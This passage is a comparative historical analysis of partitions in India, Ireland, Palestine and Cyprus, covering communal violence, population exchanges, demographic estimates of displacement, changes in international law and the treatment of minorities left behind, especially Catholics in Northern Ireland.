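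Pardesi and Ganguly compare Bengal and the Punjab at three dates. Hostile propaganda was common in both provinces throughout. Bengal had mass violence in August 1946, when its government took sides, and the Punjab in March 1947, when its government fell. By August 1947 Bengal still had an elected ministry, while the Punjab had gone five months without one and its communities were arming against each other, as in Posen's security dilemma. Some Bengali politicians had also campaigned for a united, independent Bengal, an idea with no counterpart in the Punjab. The account is plausible, but it is fairly easy to make three causes fit six observations.

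Mountbatten credited Gandhi, who was in Calcutta that August, with keeping the peace as a "one-man boundary force". Pardesi and Ganguly reject this explanation because conditions in the two provinces were so different. One of the largest differences was the number of trained soldiers.

### Veterans, police and divided armies

About a third of the 2.5 million men in Britain's wartime Indian army came from the Punjab. By mid-1947 roughly one in three Punjabi men aged 18 to 30 had served. Many of these men joined or trained armed groups, and neighbouring princely states supplied weapons to both sides.

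Jha and Wilkinson (2012), in *Does Combat Experience Foster Organizational Skill?*, tested whether veterans' combat experience affected later expulsions in their home districts. The army recruited infantry battalions from particular districts but sent them wherever the war required, so veterans from similar districts could have seen very different amounts of fighting. Because generals didn't choose battalions according to religious tension at home, a link between combat and later expulsions is unlikely to reflect older local hatreds.

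A study of the partition of India found that each additional month of combat a district's veterans had seen was associated with about 17,000 more members of the minority being "cleansed" from the district, meaning they fled, converted or died. The effect was larger where the minority was nearly as numerous as the majority. The minority suffered less where it had the experienced veterans. Lyallpur, in the western Punjab, was 63 per cent Muslim, but its Sikhs had many veterans and suffered little of the violence that occurred in similar districts nearby. Ex-soldiers later guarded them on an organised march to India.

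The larger effect in evenly balanced districts fits the critics' argument, since a small change in population there could alter the majority. VoxDev reports that many people believed they could move the border this way. But a minority nearly as large as the majority is also more threatening and owns more property worth taking, so the result doesn't show that the border was the motive. The result is stronger evidence that organisation mattered. In November 1945 the army's commander, Claude Auchinleck, predicted trouble in the United Provinces, Bihar and Bengal, where most earlier riots had occurred, but he did not foresee how much worse the Punjab would be.

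The forces meant to keep order were weak and divided. The leaders had decided in June to split the army between the two states. The Punjab Boundary Force, which operated from 1 August to 1 September, had about 7,500 effective rifles to protect 14.5 million people, or one for every 1,900. Police officers increasingly sided with their own communities.

Brass gives the example of Montgomery district, which reportedly stayed peaceful until 10 August under an impartial chief official. That official's successor, a League supporter, is said to have told a meeting two weeks later that all Sikhs should be shot. Brass cautions that nobody can verify the report without records that both governments have kept closed. If the report is accurate, the district still had a functioning authority, but it had taken one side.

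### Belfast, 1920–22

Parliament was already considering a bill with the six-county border when the worst violence in Belfast began. On 21 July 1920, days after the IRA killed a police commander in Cork whose family came from County Down, Protestant shipyard workers drove out Catholic colleagues and Protestant socialists. Attacks on Catholic homes followed, and thousands lost their jobs or fled. O'Leary attributes the violence to partition and points out that far more people died in it than had died in Ulster beforehand.

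It is hard to prove that the prospect of partition caused the violence in Belfast, because the guerrilla war elsewhere in Ireland was the immediate provocation and the source of many of the weapons. Belfast had also had deadly riots in 1886, over a plan for Irish self-government that involved no partition. Protestants there had long feared rule from Dublin, and a border was one way to address that fear.

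The first half of 1922 was the deadliest period. The treaty of December 1921 had just reopened the question of the border, the IRA was attacking the new northern government, and that government relied on an almost entirely Protestant special constabulary. The killing had largely stopped by the autumn, by which time the northern government had interned hundreds of suspects and civil war in the Free State had drawn IRA men south. The border remained unsettled until the end of 1925, but the violence did not restart once one side was firmly in control.

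### Palestine, 1947–49

Jews and Arabs in Palestine had fought before anyone officially proposed partition. Riots in 1929 killed nearly 250 people, and the Arab revolt began in 1936, a year before the Peel Commission reported. The timing in 1947 nevertheless suggests that the partition vote triggered the civil war. War did not break out when Britain announced in September that it intended to withdraw, but Arab gunmen killed Jewish bus passengers on 30 November, the day after the United Nations voted for partition.

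Reprisals soon drove the conflict. On 30 December members of the Irgun, a Jewish armed group, threw bombs at Arab workers outside the Haifa oil refinery, killing six. Arab workers inside then killed 39 Jewish colleagues, and the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, raided a nearby village and killed dozens of people. Britain refused to enforce the United Nations plan and concentrated on leaving.

In April 1948 the Haganah went on the offensive, taking towns and villages inside and outside the proposed Jewish state. Historians still dispute whether the plan it had adopted in March aimed to expel Arabs or to secure roads and territory before the neighbouring armies arrived. Irgun and Lehi fighters killed more than 100 villagers at Deir Yassin on 9 April, and Arabs elsewhere fled faster as news of the massacre spread. Four days later Arab fighters killed 78 people in a convoy bound for a Jewish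 hospital.

Israel declared independence on 14 May, and armies from Egypt, Transjordan, Syria and Iraq entered the country the next day. This war between states had other causes, including rivalry among the Arab governments, but it grew directly out of the failed partition. Publishing the border in advance had not prevented the violence. Each side could see which places it would not get under the plan, and under the 1949 armistice lines, the side that had taken more land kept it.

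### Telling the two causes apart

In India and Palestine, the prospect of a border coincided with the departure of the government that had kept order, so it is hard to say which did more harm. The 1937 Peel plan for Palestine comes closer to showing the effect of the prospect alone, because Britain proposed partition while intending to stay. The Arab revolt, which had paused in late 1936, resumed within months of the plan and reached its height in 1938. Thousands of people died before the British army suppressed it. The prospect of partition could therefore provoke serious violence even when the state was not collapsing, although neither community carried out mass expulsions while British troops remained.

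If people were fighting over where the line would run, attacks should have clustered in districts that could have gone to either side, and fallen off there once the line was public. If the collapse of authority was the main cause, attacks should have followed the loss of impartial police and troops, wherever the district lay. Jha and Wilkinson's measure can't settle this, because it compares censuses taken twenty years apart and doesn't show when anyone fled or died. Comparing the dates of attacks in each district with the dates when its officials and garrisons changed could settle it.

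## Moving populations across the new border

Advocates of population transfer usually concede that it is cruel. Like Kaufmann, they think frightened minorities will flee anyway, and they add that an organised transfer can compensate people and settle the matter for good. *Cutting Out the Ulcer and Washing Away the Incubus of the Past* (Moses, 2020) reports that analysts who advised governments in the 1930s and 1940s tied transfer closely to partition and defended it as a modern way to prevent ethnic civil wars. One precedent was the compulsory exchange that Greece and Turkey agreed at Lausanne in 1923, which the Peel Commission praised for ending years of friction between the two countries.

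### The Greek–Turkish exchange

Most of the Greek refugees fled before anybody signed an agreement. Turkish forces defeated a Greek army in western Anatolia in the late summer of 1922. *The Urban Settlement of Refugees, 1923–1930* (Kapokakis, Kyramargiou and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 913,000 people reached Greece between early September and early November. More than 1.2 million eventually arrived, in a country that previously had about 5.5 million inhabitants. Between 350,000 and 400,000 Muslims moved from Greece to Turkey, most of them after the agreement.

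The *Convention Concerning the Exchange of Greek and Turkish Populations* (1923), published by the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, required Turkish citizens of the Greek Orthodox religion to move to Greece and Greek citizens of the Muslim religion to move to Turkey, starting on 1 May 1923. None of them could return to live without permission from the government they had left. Because religion decided who moved, Orthodox Christians who spoke only Turkish went to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete went to Turkey. The convention also covered everyone who had left since October 1912, when the Balkan Wars began, but it exempted the Greeks of Constantinople and the Muslims of Western Thrace.

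The convention's main effect on the Greeks who had already fled was to stop them from going home. Philipp Ther's *The Dark Side of Nation-States* treats such a ban on return as the point at which flight becomes ethnic cleansing, because refugees rarely think of their flight as final until a government stops them from returning. But the convention also uprooted many Muslims in Greece who had not fled. Kaufmann's claim that people will leave anyway therefore fits most of the Greeks much better than it fits the Muslims.

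On paper, the property rules were generous. People could take their movable goods free of duty. A commission of four Greeks, four Turks and three neutral members would value everything else in gold currency, after giving the owner a hearing. Their new country would give them property of the same kind and value, and the two governments would settle the difference between the two totals. To take invented figures, if Greeks leaving Turkey had left property worth £100 million and Muslims leaving Greece had left property worth £40 million, Turkey would have owed Greece £60 million.

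The commission never finished this work. Arhire (2025), in *Relațiile dintre Grecia și Turcia (1923-1930)*, describes years of disputes over how to apply the convention. In 1930 the two governments cancelled most of the claims against each other, and Greece agreed to pay £425,000, according to the Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Turkish friendship convention of 1930*. After that, refugees could seek compensation only from their own government. Greek Ancestry's *Lausanne Centennial* notes that refugees who chose the urban compensation scheme in Greece never received the full value of what they had lost.

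Nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. According to a 1923 press report preserved by Papers Past, a relief worker who visited the camps at Piraeus found that 180 babies under a year old had died. Cosmos Philly, a Greek American community news site, reports that one in five refugees died within a year in the worst regions of Greece. Many of those refugees had fled in chaos, but Muslims who travelled under the convention also suffered. The Lausanne Project (2022) describes overcrowded Turkish shelters where contagious disease was widespread, and families who lived in coal mines for months. Hundreds of refugees marched in protest in Istanbul in December 1924.

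Resettlement in Greece depended on foreign loans arranged through the League of Nations. An independent commission received 820,000 hectares of land and spent 86 per cent of its money in the countryside, partly to create a Greek majority along the northern border. In 1927 about 615,000 refugees, more than half the total, lived in towns, and Kapokakis and colleagues find that most of them had received no help. Their descendants have nevertheless integrated well. In *Long-Term Effects of the 1923 Mass Refugee Inflow on Social Cohesion*, Murard finds a high rate of intermarriage with other Greeks by the 2000s.

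Greece and Turkey signed a treaty of friendship in October 1930, and *Ankara, Treaty of (1930)* dates their next major conflict to the Cyprus crisis of the 1950s. The population exchange was only partly responsible for this. Greece had lost the war decisively and gave up its ambitions in Anatolia. Petropulos, in *The Compulsory Exchange of Populations*, stresses that Greece also negotiated directly with the victor, and contrasts the speed of this settlement with the long Arab–Israeli dispute. Each government also gave the incoming refugees citizenship and dropped any demand that they return.

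### Two kinds of movement in India

The later movements differed in scale, in how much governments organised them and in whether anyone could return. The Indian figures in the table come from the 1951 censuses, and the others are commonly cited estimates.

| Movement | People who moved | Role of governments | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's western border, 1947–51 | About 10.7 million arrivals | Joint military evacuation of the Punjab from September 1947 | Hardly any |
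| India's eastern border, from 1947 | About 3.2 million arrivals by 1951; several million later | India tried to discourage an exchange | Some in the early years |
| Palestine, 1947–49 | 700,000–750,000 Palestinian Arabs | Flight and expulsion during war | Israel barred nearly all |
| Cyprus, 1974–75 | About 160,000 Greek Cypriots and 45,000 Turkish Cypriots | Flight, then an agreement on those who remained | Hardly any |

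The leaders who agreed to divide India had not planned to exchange its people, but they accepted an exchange in the Punjab after the massacres of August 1947. Early in September, India and Pakistan set up military organisations to escort people who were already fleeing or in danger. They travelled by train, by lorry and on foot, and one column from Lyallpur reportedly contained 400,000 people. Nobody recorded deaths separately for escorted and unescorted refugees, so it is impossible to say how many lives the escorts saved, but an earlier start would probably have saved more.

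*The Big March* (Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, 2008) compares censuses to show that the separation was almost complete. Between 1931 and 1951, the Muslim share of Indian Punjab's population fell from 30 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The Hindu and Sikh share of Pakistani Punjab fell from about 22 per cent to 0.16 per cent. Amritsar district had more than half a million Muslims in 1931 and 4,000 in 1951.

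Bengal's minorities moved slowly and in much smaller proportions. Over the same twenty years, Hindus fell from about 30 to 22 per cent of the population in the east, and Muslims from about 30 to 19 per cent in West Bengal. India's government had helped organise the exchange in the Punjab but took steps to prevent one in Bengal. Hindus kept leaving the east for decades, with surges after riots in 1950 and 1964 and during the war of 1971. The slow pace gave some families time to sell their property or send one member ahead, but it also meant that West Bengal's government never knew how many refugees to expect and had little abandoned land to give them.

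### Counting the people who left and the people who disappeared

Arrivals are easier to measure than departures, since the 1951 censuses asked people whether they had moved because of partition. The censuses recorded 7.3 million arrivals in India, 6.5 million in West Pakistan and 0.7 million in what is now Bangladesh, or 14.5 million in total. Nobody had counted departures, so Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated them for 287 districts they could match between the 1931 and 1951 censuses. They did not use the 1941 census because it was incomplete and rival communities had tried to influence it.

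For each district, they estimated how large the minority would have been in 1951 without partition, and subtracted the number actually there:

departures = (minority in 1931 × expected growth) − minority in 1951

Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated the minority's expected growth from the majority's growth, because so many members of the minority had left. They excluded newcomers from the majority's growth and adjusted it by the ratio of minority to majority growth between 1901 and 1921. In their example, a district has 100,000 Muslims in 1931 and should have 200,000 by 1951. If the census finds only 50,000, then 150,000 have left.

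This method gives an estimate of 17.9 million people leaving their homes, 3.4 million more than arrived. The figure for missing people that VoxDev cites comes from this difference. About 2.1 million of the missing disappeared along the Punjab border, in similar proportions on each side, at 16.1 per cent of the Muslims who moved and 15.6 per cent of the Hindus and Sikhs.

A small error in the growth rate makes a large difference to the number missing. *The Partition of India* (Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, 2009) puts departures at 16.7 million, only 7 per cent below the earlier estimate, but this cuts the number missing by more than a third, from 3.4 million to 2.2 million. The 2008 estimate of 1.3 million missing in Bengal is another reason for caution, because Bengal had far less violence and the famine of 1943–44 makes its expected population hard to calculate. The Punjab figure is more credible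 because Kenneth Hill and colleagues, using a different demographic method, found between 2.2 million and 2.9 million missing there. Even so, it is only a rough upper limit on deaths.

### Abandoned land and new divisions

Refugees tended to settle in places that others had left. About 450,000 people left Delhi and about 500,000 arrived. Bharadwaj and colleagues find the same pattern when they compare districts equally far from the border. The most likely reason is that both governments gave incoming refugees the houses and fields of those who had gone.

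The exchange of land was far less even than the exchange of people. Hindus and Sikhs had left 4.3 million acres of irrigated land in Pakistan, while Muslims had left 1.3 million in Indian Punjab. *Displacement and Development* (Bharadwaj and Mirza 2019) explains how Indian officials divided the smaller area among the refugees. They measured claims in "standard acres", which adjusted for soil quality, and cut large claims more heavily than small ones. A refugee who had owned ten standard acres lost a quarter of the claim, while the rate of cut reached 95 per cent for claims above 500.

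Between 1957 and 2009, wheat yields were 9.4 per cent higher in Indian districts that had received many refugees than in those that had received few. The difference emerged when new seeds and fertilisers spread in the 1960s. Bharadwaj and Mirza find no sign that the refugees had gone to better land. They suggest that literacy, access to credit and the consolidation of scattered plots may explain the higher yields, but caution that these districts may also have received more government aid. Their study compares districts within India, so it cannot show that India as a whole gained from the upheaval.

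Moving people also created divisions within each religious group. The Muslims who arrived in Pakistan were much better educated than those already there. In Karachi, the first capital, newcomers made up 91 per cent of those who could read. Before partition the literate minority had been mostly Hindu and Sikh, but afterwards the literacy gap was between Muslim newcomers and Muslim natives. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this gap shaped Pakistan's later conflicts.

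Bhattacharya and Mukhopadhyay (2026) find lasting damage in India too, in *Forced Displacement and Social Capital in the Long Run*. They used a 2007 survey, which did not cover the Punjab, to study six states where many refugees had arrived without a similar number of people leaving. People in districts with more refugees in 1951 reported less trust and took less part in community life. Those districts also had more riots, mostly between Hindus and Muslims, from partition until the mid-1990s, although they had not had more riots before partition. The riots account for about a fifth of the effect on trust.

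This seems to conflict with the good results in Greece. One possible explanation is that Greece gave many refugees land and houses, whereas West Bengal had little land to spare and sent some refugees to infertile districts in other states. Another is that the Indian districts still had large Muslim minorities. The two studies measure different things and can't show which explanation is right, but both suggest that the effects of a transfer depend heavily on what happens after people arrive.

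### Flight and expulsion in Palestine

Palestinian Arabs left in several waves. Tens of thousands, many of them prosperous townspeople, left in the first months of the civil war. Perhaps 300,000 had left by mid-May 1948, before the neighbouring armies entered the country. In July, Israeli troops expelled some 50,000 people from Lydda and Ramle, and many more fled or were expelled during the offensives that autumn.

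Historians disagree about how far the Zionist leadership intended the displacement of Palestinian Arabs in 1948. Walid Khalidi and Ilan Pappé argue that the Haganah's plan of March 1948 was designed to expel them, and that it followed years in which Zionist leaders had discussed transfer. Benny Morris, working from Israeli archives, found many expulsions but no general order. In his account, the causes varied by place and included attacks, fear of massacre, the departure of local leaders, direct expulsion and sometimes Arab instructions to leave. Efraim Karsh mostly blames Arab leaders, who rejected partition, went to war and, in Haifa, chose evacuation even though the Jewish mayor asked people to stay.

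Much of the disagreement is about what the lack of a written order proves. Khalidi and Pappé think that similar expulsions in many places reveal a common policy. In his later work, Morris gives more weight to earlier Zionist thinking about transfer and accepts that commanders could act on what they believed their leaders wanted. The evidence shows that some people were forced out of Lydda and Ramle, and that at least some departures from Haifa did not follow an Israeli plan.

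Historians disagree much less about what came next. In the summer of 1948 Israel's government decided to bar the refugees from returning, and it destroyed hundreds of villages or settled Jewish immigrants in them. By Ther's definition, the decision to bar their return made the displacement ethnic cleansing, even where people had first left out of fear.

More than 800,000 Jews also left Arab countries and Iran between 1948 and the 1970s, and roughly 600,000 of them went to Israel. Some fled riots, arrests and discriminatory laws, while others left for religious or economic reasons or because Zionist organisers encouraged them. In 1950 Iraq allowed Jews to emigrate if they gave up their citizenship, and a year later it froze their property.

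No treaty linked the Palestinian and Jewish movements, and the Palestinians had no say in what Iraq or Yemen did to its Jews. Israeli politicians have nonetheless often described the two movements as an exchange of populations. The comparison is fair in one respect, since both groups lost homes and property and few members of either went back. In 1951 Israel announced that it would set the frozen property of Iraqi Jews against any compensation it owed to Palestinians. That might have settled the accounts between governments, but it would not have compensated the families on either side.

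### Cyprus and the Vienna agreement

A year after the flight of 1974, thousands of Turkish Cypriots were still in the south, including some who had sheltered in a British military base until early 1975. Several thousand Greek Cypriots remained in the north. On 2 August 1975, leaders of the two communities met in Vienna and agreed that Turkish Cypriots could go north with help from United Nations peacekeepers. Greek Cypriots in the north could stay, with schools, medical care and freedom of movement, or leave at their own request.

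More than 8,000 Turkish Cypriots moved north within weeks. Most of the Greek Cypriots in the north eventually left too, partly because the authorities there did not provide what the agreement had promised. Turkish Cypriot leaders have called the agreement an exchange of populations, while Greek Cypriot leaders insist it was a humanitarian arrangement that left everyone's right to return intact. The text supports the Greek Cypriot reading, since it compelled nobody to move and did not mention giving up property, but in practice the agreement completed the separation that the invasion had begun.

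### Why a claim can outlive the people who moved

The number of refugees does not determine how long their claims last. About twenty times as many people moved in India as in Palestine, yet few families from the Punjab still demand to go back. India and Pakistan made the refugees citizens and used abandoned property to compensate them. After negotiations over urban property failed, India took legal ownership in 1954 of the property Muslims had left behind so that it could pay its own refugees. Many individuals lost heavily, but no government kept their return as a national aim.

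The Palestinians had no state that could accept a settlement on their behalf. In Resolution 194, passed in December 1948, the United Nations General Assembly said that refugees willing to live in peace with their neighbours should be allowed home as soon as practicable, and that those who chose not to return should receive compensation. Palestinians believe this recognises an individual right that no negotiator can give away. Israeli governments reply that the resolution was only a recommendation, and that the return of all the refugees would end the country's Jewish majority.

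In 1950 Israel placed the refugees' land under a state custodian, who could transfer it to new users. The United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees also registers the children and grandchildren of the people who left, and about 6 million people are now on its rolls. Jordan gave most of its refugees citizenship, but Lebanon did not, so many families there have no other country to belong to. Money may eventually settle an inherited claim to a house, but a claim to belong to a homeland is harder to settle this way, since a person can accept payment for a field and still want to live near it.

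In Cyprus, courts have continued to recognise ownership of property across the dividing line. Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who owned land in Kyrenia, sued Turkey at the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled in 1996 that she was still the legal owner, because the unrecognised northern state could not lawfully take the land, and Turkey later paid her damages for the loss of its use. The court was more cautious in *Demopoulos v. Turkey* in 2010. It said that after some 35 years, returning every property could mean evicting large numbers of people living there, and it told claimants to apply first to a commission in the north that can offer return, exchange or compensation. In the south, a guardian appointed by the republic's government holds Turkish Cypriot property until there is a settlement.

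Compensation claims in Ireland were small enough for governments to pay. Besides the people driven out in Belfast, a smaller number of Protestants and other loyalists fled intimidation in the south. A committee in London paid southern loyalists more than £2 million between the wars. Nobody organised a population transfer in either direction. People could move freely between the two parts of Ireland, so those who had left could visit, trade or go back.

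### How international law changed

In the first half of the twentieth century, governments treated removing populations as a legitimate part of making peace. Ther calculates that ethnic cleansing affected at least 30 million people in Europe during the century, and finds that it most often took the form of removals agreed between states. As late as August 1945, the Allies agreed at Potsdam that Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary could transfer their German populations if they did so in an "orderly and humane" manner. About a week later, the same powers signed the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which was to try German leaders for crimes that included deporting civilians.

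The prohibition widened over the next half-century. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying power to deport people from occupied territory or forcibly transfer them within it, whatever its motive. The occupier may evacuate an area for the residents' safety or for urgent military reasons, but must bring them home once fighting there has ended. In 1963 a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights banned states from expelling their own citizens. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made forcible transfer a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

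The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that an agreement between political leaders or military commanders can't make a removal lawful, because only the people being moved can consent to it. A compulsory exchange on the Lausanne model would therefore be illegal today even if both governments signed it. The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia reversed the Lausanne principle by giving refugees the right to return to their homes and recover their property.

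A government may still help people who want to move, but their consent is hard to judge when they belong to a frightened minority. Ther, following the Polish historian Krystyna Kersten, distinguishes direct force from the pressure people feel when they see no future for themselves where they live. The Turkish Cypriots who went north in 1975 left by choice under the terms of the agreement, but many had spent a year under guard or surrounded by people they feared.

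## Minorities left on either side of the border

None of the four partitions separated everyone. People who stayed on the other group's side of the border often kept their homes but lost their old political position. A Catholic farmer in County Tyrone had belonged to a three-quarters majority in Ireland as a whole, but after 1921 he belonged to a minority of about a third in Northern Ireland. O'Leary notes that Irish nationalists saw a double standard, because Britain had refused to impose on Ireland a system opposed by a quarter of its people but then created a province opposed by a third of its own.

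Having a smaller share of the electorate hurts a minority most when people vote on the border itself. A community with a third of the votes can find allies when parties compete over taxes or wages, but when they compete over which state should exist, it loses every election by about the same margin and the majority has little reason to seek its support.

A new border can also make the minority look disloyal, because its members share a religion or language with the government of the neighbouring state. Their own government may therefore keep them out of the police, which gives them a reason to seek help from the neighbour. The neighbouring government can then protest, bargain or make threats on their behalf, so a local dispute over council housing may escalate into a conflict between states.

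The table's figures for India come from Scroll.in's *India's religious composition has largely remained same since first Census in 1951*. Those for East Bengal, now Bangladesh, come from Refworld's *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples* (2018) and Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh sees fall in Hindu population*. The rest are census figures or official estimates.

| Minority | Share soon after partition | Share in the latest census |
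|---|---|---|
| Catholics in Northern Ireland | 33.5% (1926) | 42.3% (2021) |
| Protestants in the Irish Free State, later the Republic | About 7% (1926) | About 3% (2022) |
| Muslims in India | 9.8% (1951) | 14.2% (2011) |
| Hindus in East Bengal | 22% (1951) | 7.95% (2022) |
| Arabs in Israel | About 14% (1949) | About 21%, including East Jerusalem (2022) |

India postponed its 2021 census and now plans to hold it in early 2027. In Northern Ireland in 2021, 45.7 per cent of people were Catholic or had been raised Catholic, and 43.5 per cent were, or had been raised, Protestant or another Christian denomination, so neither community now has a majority. The minorities left on each side in Cyprus are too small to show as percentages.

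### Northern Ireland under one party

The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to the Belfast parliament from 1921 until Britain suspended the parliament in 1972. Nationalists never held a ministry. An act of 1931 protecting wild birds is usually said to be the only law a nationalist member got passed in that time.

Unionists had reason to feel insecure at first. Nationalists had won Derry city and the county councils of Fermanagh and Tyrone in 1920. The Irish Story's *Revisiting the Northern Ireland Civil Rights Movement* notes that these councils still gave their allegiance to Dublin in mid-1922. Britain had introduced proportional representation for the 1920 elections to protect minorities in both parts of Ireland. The Belfast government abolished it for local elections in 1922 and redrew many of the electoral areas the next year.

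In *How much discrimination was there under the unionist regime, 1921-68?*, the political scientist John Whyte (1983) compares the 1920 council election results with those from the 1930s onwards, when nationalists were no longer boycotting elections. By then, unionists had gained thirteen councils that nationalists had won in 1920 and two that had been evenly divided. Nationalists controlled eleven of the 73 councils, and the largest of those eleven had about 12,000 inhabitants.

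Derry shows how this worked. An official inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cameron published these figures for 1967:

| Ward | Catholic voters | Other voters | Councillors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 10,047 | 1,138 | 8 nationalists |
| North | 2,530 | 3,946 | 8 unionists |
| Waterside | 1,852 | 3,697 | 4 unionists |
| **Total** | **14,429** | **8,781** | **8 nationalists, 12 unionists** |

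Catholics were 62 per cent of the voters but elected 40 per cent of the councillors. About 70 per cent of Catholic voters lived in the South Ward, where thousands of their votes made no difference to the result. Government papers show that the Ministry of Home Affairs and local unionists designed the 1936 boundaries for this purpose. Unionists argued in public that people who paid more in local taxes deserved more representation. Whyte replies that this argument only explains how the gerrymander worked, and that by 1969 three-quarters of council revenue came from central grants.

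Boundaries for the Belfast parliament harmed nationalists much less. They held twelve seats under proportional representation and eleven after it was abolished in 1929. The main losers were Labour and independent unionists, the members least tied to the border question, so the change left voters with fewer ways to vote on other issues.

Public housing affected local elections because usually only owners and tenants of a home, and their spouses, could vote in them. A council that housed a married couple therefore added two votes to a ward. Derry's council rehoused Catholics almost entirely in the South Ward. Cameron found that unionist councils in several western districts delayed housing schemes that might cost them seats. In 1968 a council in County Tyrone gave a house at Caledon to an unmarried 19-year-old Protestant who worked for a unionist politician, while Catholic families nearby badly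 needed homes. Protests over that house helped start the civil rights marches.

Catholics held about 40 per cent of councils' labouring jobs in 1951 but fewer than 12 per cent of senior posts. They filled 6 per cent of the higher ranks of the civil service in both 1927 and 1959. Worse schooling accounted for part of the gap. Some Catholics also refused to serve a state they rejected, and a nationalist politician publicly called one Catholic judge a "Judas Iscariot". But ministers also kept qualified Catholics out, and in the 1950s one official's superior told him that his religion might prevent any further promotion.

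A committee proposed in 1922 that Catholics should have a third of the places in the new police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary. Catholics never filled that many, and their share fell from 17 per cent in 1936 to 11 per cent in 1969. The part-time Special Constabulary remained entirely Protestant. The Special Powers Act of 1922 let the government imprison suspects without trial and ban meetings and publications. Parliament made the act permanent in 1933, mainly because nationalist members used the debates on its renewal to air their grievances. Whyte concludes that the police wavered between impartiality and partisanship, and were becoming more impartial before 1968.

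### The unionist account

Unionists have replied that critics describe the worst districts as if they were the whole province. Gudgin (1999), in *Discrimination in Housing and Employment under the Stormont Administration*, uses the 1971 census to show that Catholics were 26.1 per cent of households but occupied 30.7 per cent of council homes. A 1968 survey found that Catholics were more likely than Protestants to live in public housing in five of six income groups. The exception was very large families, where Protestants did better by 12 percentage points.

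Gudgin also points to nationalist-run councils. In Newry, Catholics had all but 22 of 765 council houses in 1963. Downpatrick tried a points system, which gave most houses to Catholics because they had larger families. It then tried separate lists for each religion, which gave houses to single Protestants while large Catholic families waited, and Gudgin asks why nobody marched about that.

Whyte and Gudgin disagree more about which facts matter than about the facts themselves. Whyte accepts that housing was fair in most of Northern Ireland, and finds no complaints against most councils. Nearly three-quarters of the complaints came from a western area with less than a quarter of the population. In that area, the two communities were nearly equal in size or Catholics were the majority, so a few dozen houses or a new ward boundary could decide who governed. The average for the whole province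 could therefore be fair even if there was deliberate unfairness where control was at stake.

The unionist explanation for the gap in jobs is weaker. Kingsley, who defends the unionist record, says few Catholics in Derry had white-collar council jobs because they refused to apply, according to a summary by CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict. Cameron heard evidence that they didn't apply because they expected to be turned down. Both could be true, and each would reinforce the other.

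Unionists have a better case on emergency powers. Belfast had 83 violent deaths in the first ten weeks of 1922, and the IRA mounted new campaigns against Northern Ireland in later decades. Governments in Dublin also used emergency laws against the IRA and, unlike the Belfast government, executed people under them. But even academics friendly to the unionists thought the Special Powers Act went further than the danger required.

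### The conflict of 1968–98 and the Agreement

Melaugh says in *Discrimination* that complaints of unequal treatment were the main force behind the civil rights movement. Its marchers asked for equal treatment in voting, housing and jobs within Northern Ireland, but many unionists saw the movement as a new attack on the border, and police and loyalist crowds assaulted marchers. In August 1969 Protestant mobs burned Catholic streets in Belfast, and the Irish cabinet considered sending troops across the border. O'Leary says this led directly to Britain's decision to send its own troops. According to several accounts, money from people in the Irish government also helped establish the Provisional IRA.

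About 3,500 people died in the next three decades, more than half of them civilians, in a population of about 1.5 million. Republican groups, chiefly the Provisional IRA, killed roughly 60 per cent of them, loyalist groups about 30 per cent, and the British army and local security forces about 10 per cent. About seven times as many people died as in the violence of 1920–22, so a count of deaths taken forty years after Ireland's partition would have missed most of those in the north.

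Discrimination explains only part of this. By 1972, the deadliest year, the government had conceded equal votes in local elections, created an independent housing authority and disbanded the Special Constabulary. The IRA was fighting for a united Ireland, which these reforms could not provide. The authorities also made enemies. In August 1971 they began imprisoning suspects without trial, at first almost all of them Catholics, and in January 1972 British paratroopers shot dead thirteen unarmed people at a march in Derry.

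O'Leary blames the war on the unionist government's loss of control rather than on mixed settlement as such. The two communities had lived in similar proportions for decades without a war on this scale, which supports this explanation. But unionists had kept control partly by excluding Catholics, so their control was a poor basis for lasting peace.

A first power-sharing government collapsed in May 1974 after a strike by Protestant workers. The second attempt came with the Agreement of April 1998, which 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic approved. Its rules make it impossible for either community to govern alone:

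- A unionist and a nationalist normally lead the government jointly, with equal powers, and if one resigns the other loses office too.
- Parties take ministries in proportion to their seats in the Assembly.
- Contested decisions need support from both sides, such as 60 per cent of all members voting and at least 40 per cent of each bloc.
- Northern Ireland stays in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people votes to join the Republic.
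- People born there may be British citizens, Irish citizens or both.

The Republic replaced its constitutional claim to the north with a hope for unity by consent. A reformed police service recruited equal numbers of Catholics and others for ten years, and the Catholic share of officers rose from about 8 to about 30 per cent.

Gudgin objects that these rules treat Protestants as people who can't be trusted to govern even when they win a majority. He adds that Spain and Italy faced stubborn violence without adopting power sharing. But Italy did adopt a form of power sharing in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province where separatists had set off bombs. The 1972 settlement there requires the provincial government to reflect the strength of each language group. Northern Ireland's rules also now protect unionists, who lost their Assembly majority in 2017.

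Power sharing in Northern Ireland has worked badly as a way to run hospitals or pass budgets. Walkouts and suspensions have stopped the institutions for about ten years in total since 1999, but none of these breakdowns led back to war. Britain could govern from London in the meantime, and everyone could still lawfully pursue the constitutional outcome they wanted.

The Protestant minority in the south met much less hostility than northern Catholics. Its share of the population fell from about 10 per cent in 1911 to 7 per cent in 1926, as British soldiers and officials left and some families fled. The first Free State government appointed former unionists to the senate, and Protestants remained prominent in business and the professions. But the state's laws increasingly followed Catholic teaching; for example, the constitution banned divorce from 1937 to 1995. Protestants may have met less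 hostility because they were too few to threaten anyone's hold on power, or because most of them soon accepted the new state.

### Minorities as hostages in India and Pakistan

Partition left about 35 million Muslims in India. In the 1940s the Muslim League had told them they would be safe because Pakistan would have Hindu and Sikh minorities. The League argued that if India mistreated its Muslims, Pakistan's minorities would suffer in return, so neither government would dare to start. In an interview in Ashraf (2016), *On the Partition issue, Jinnah and Ambedkar were on the same page*, the historian Venkat Dhulipala calls this a balance of terror and thinks many people found it believable.

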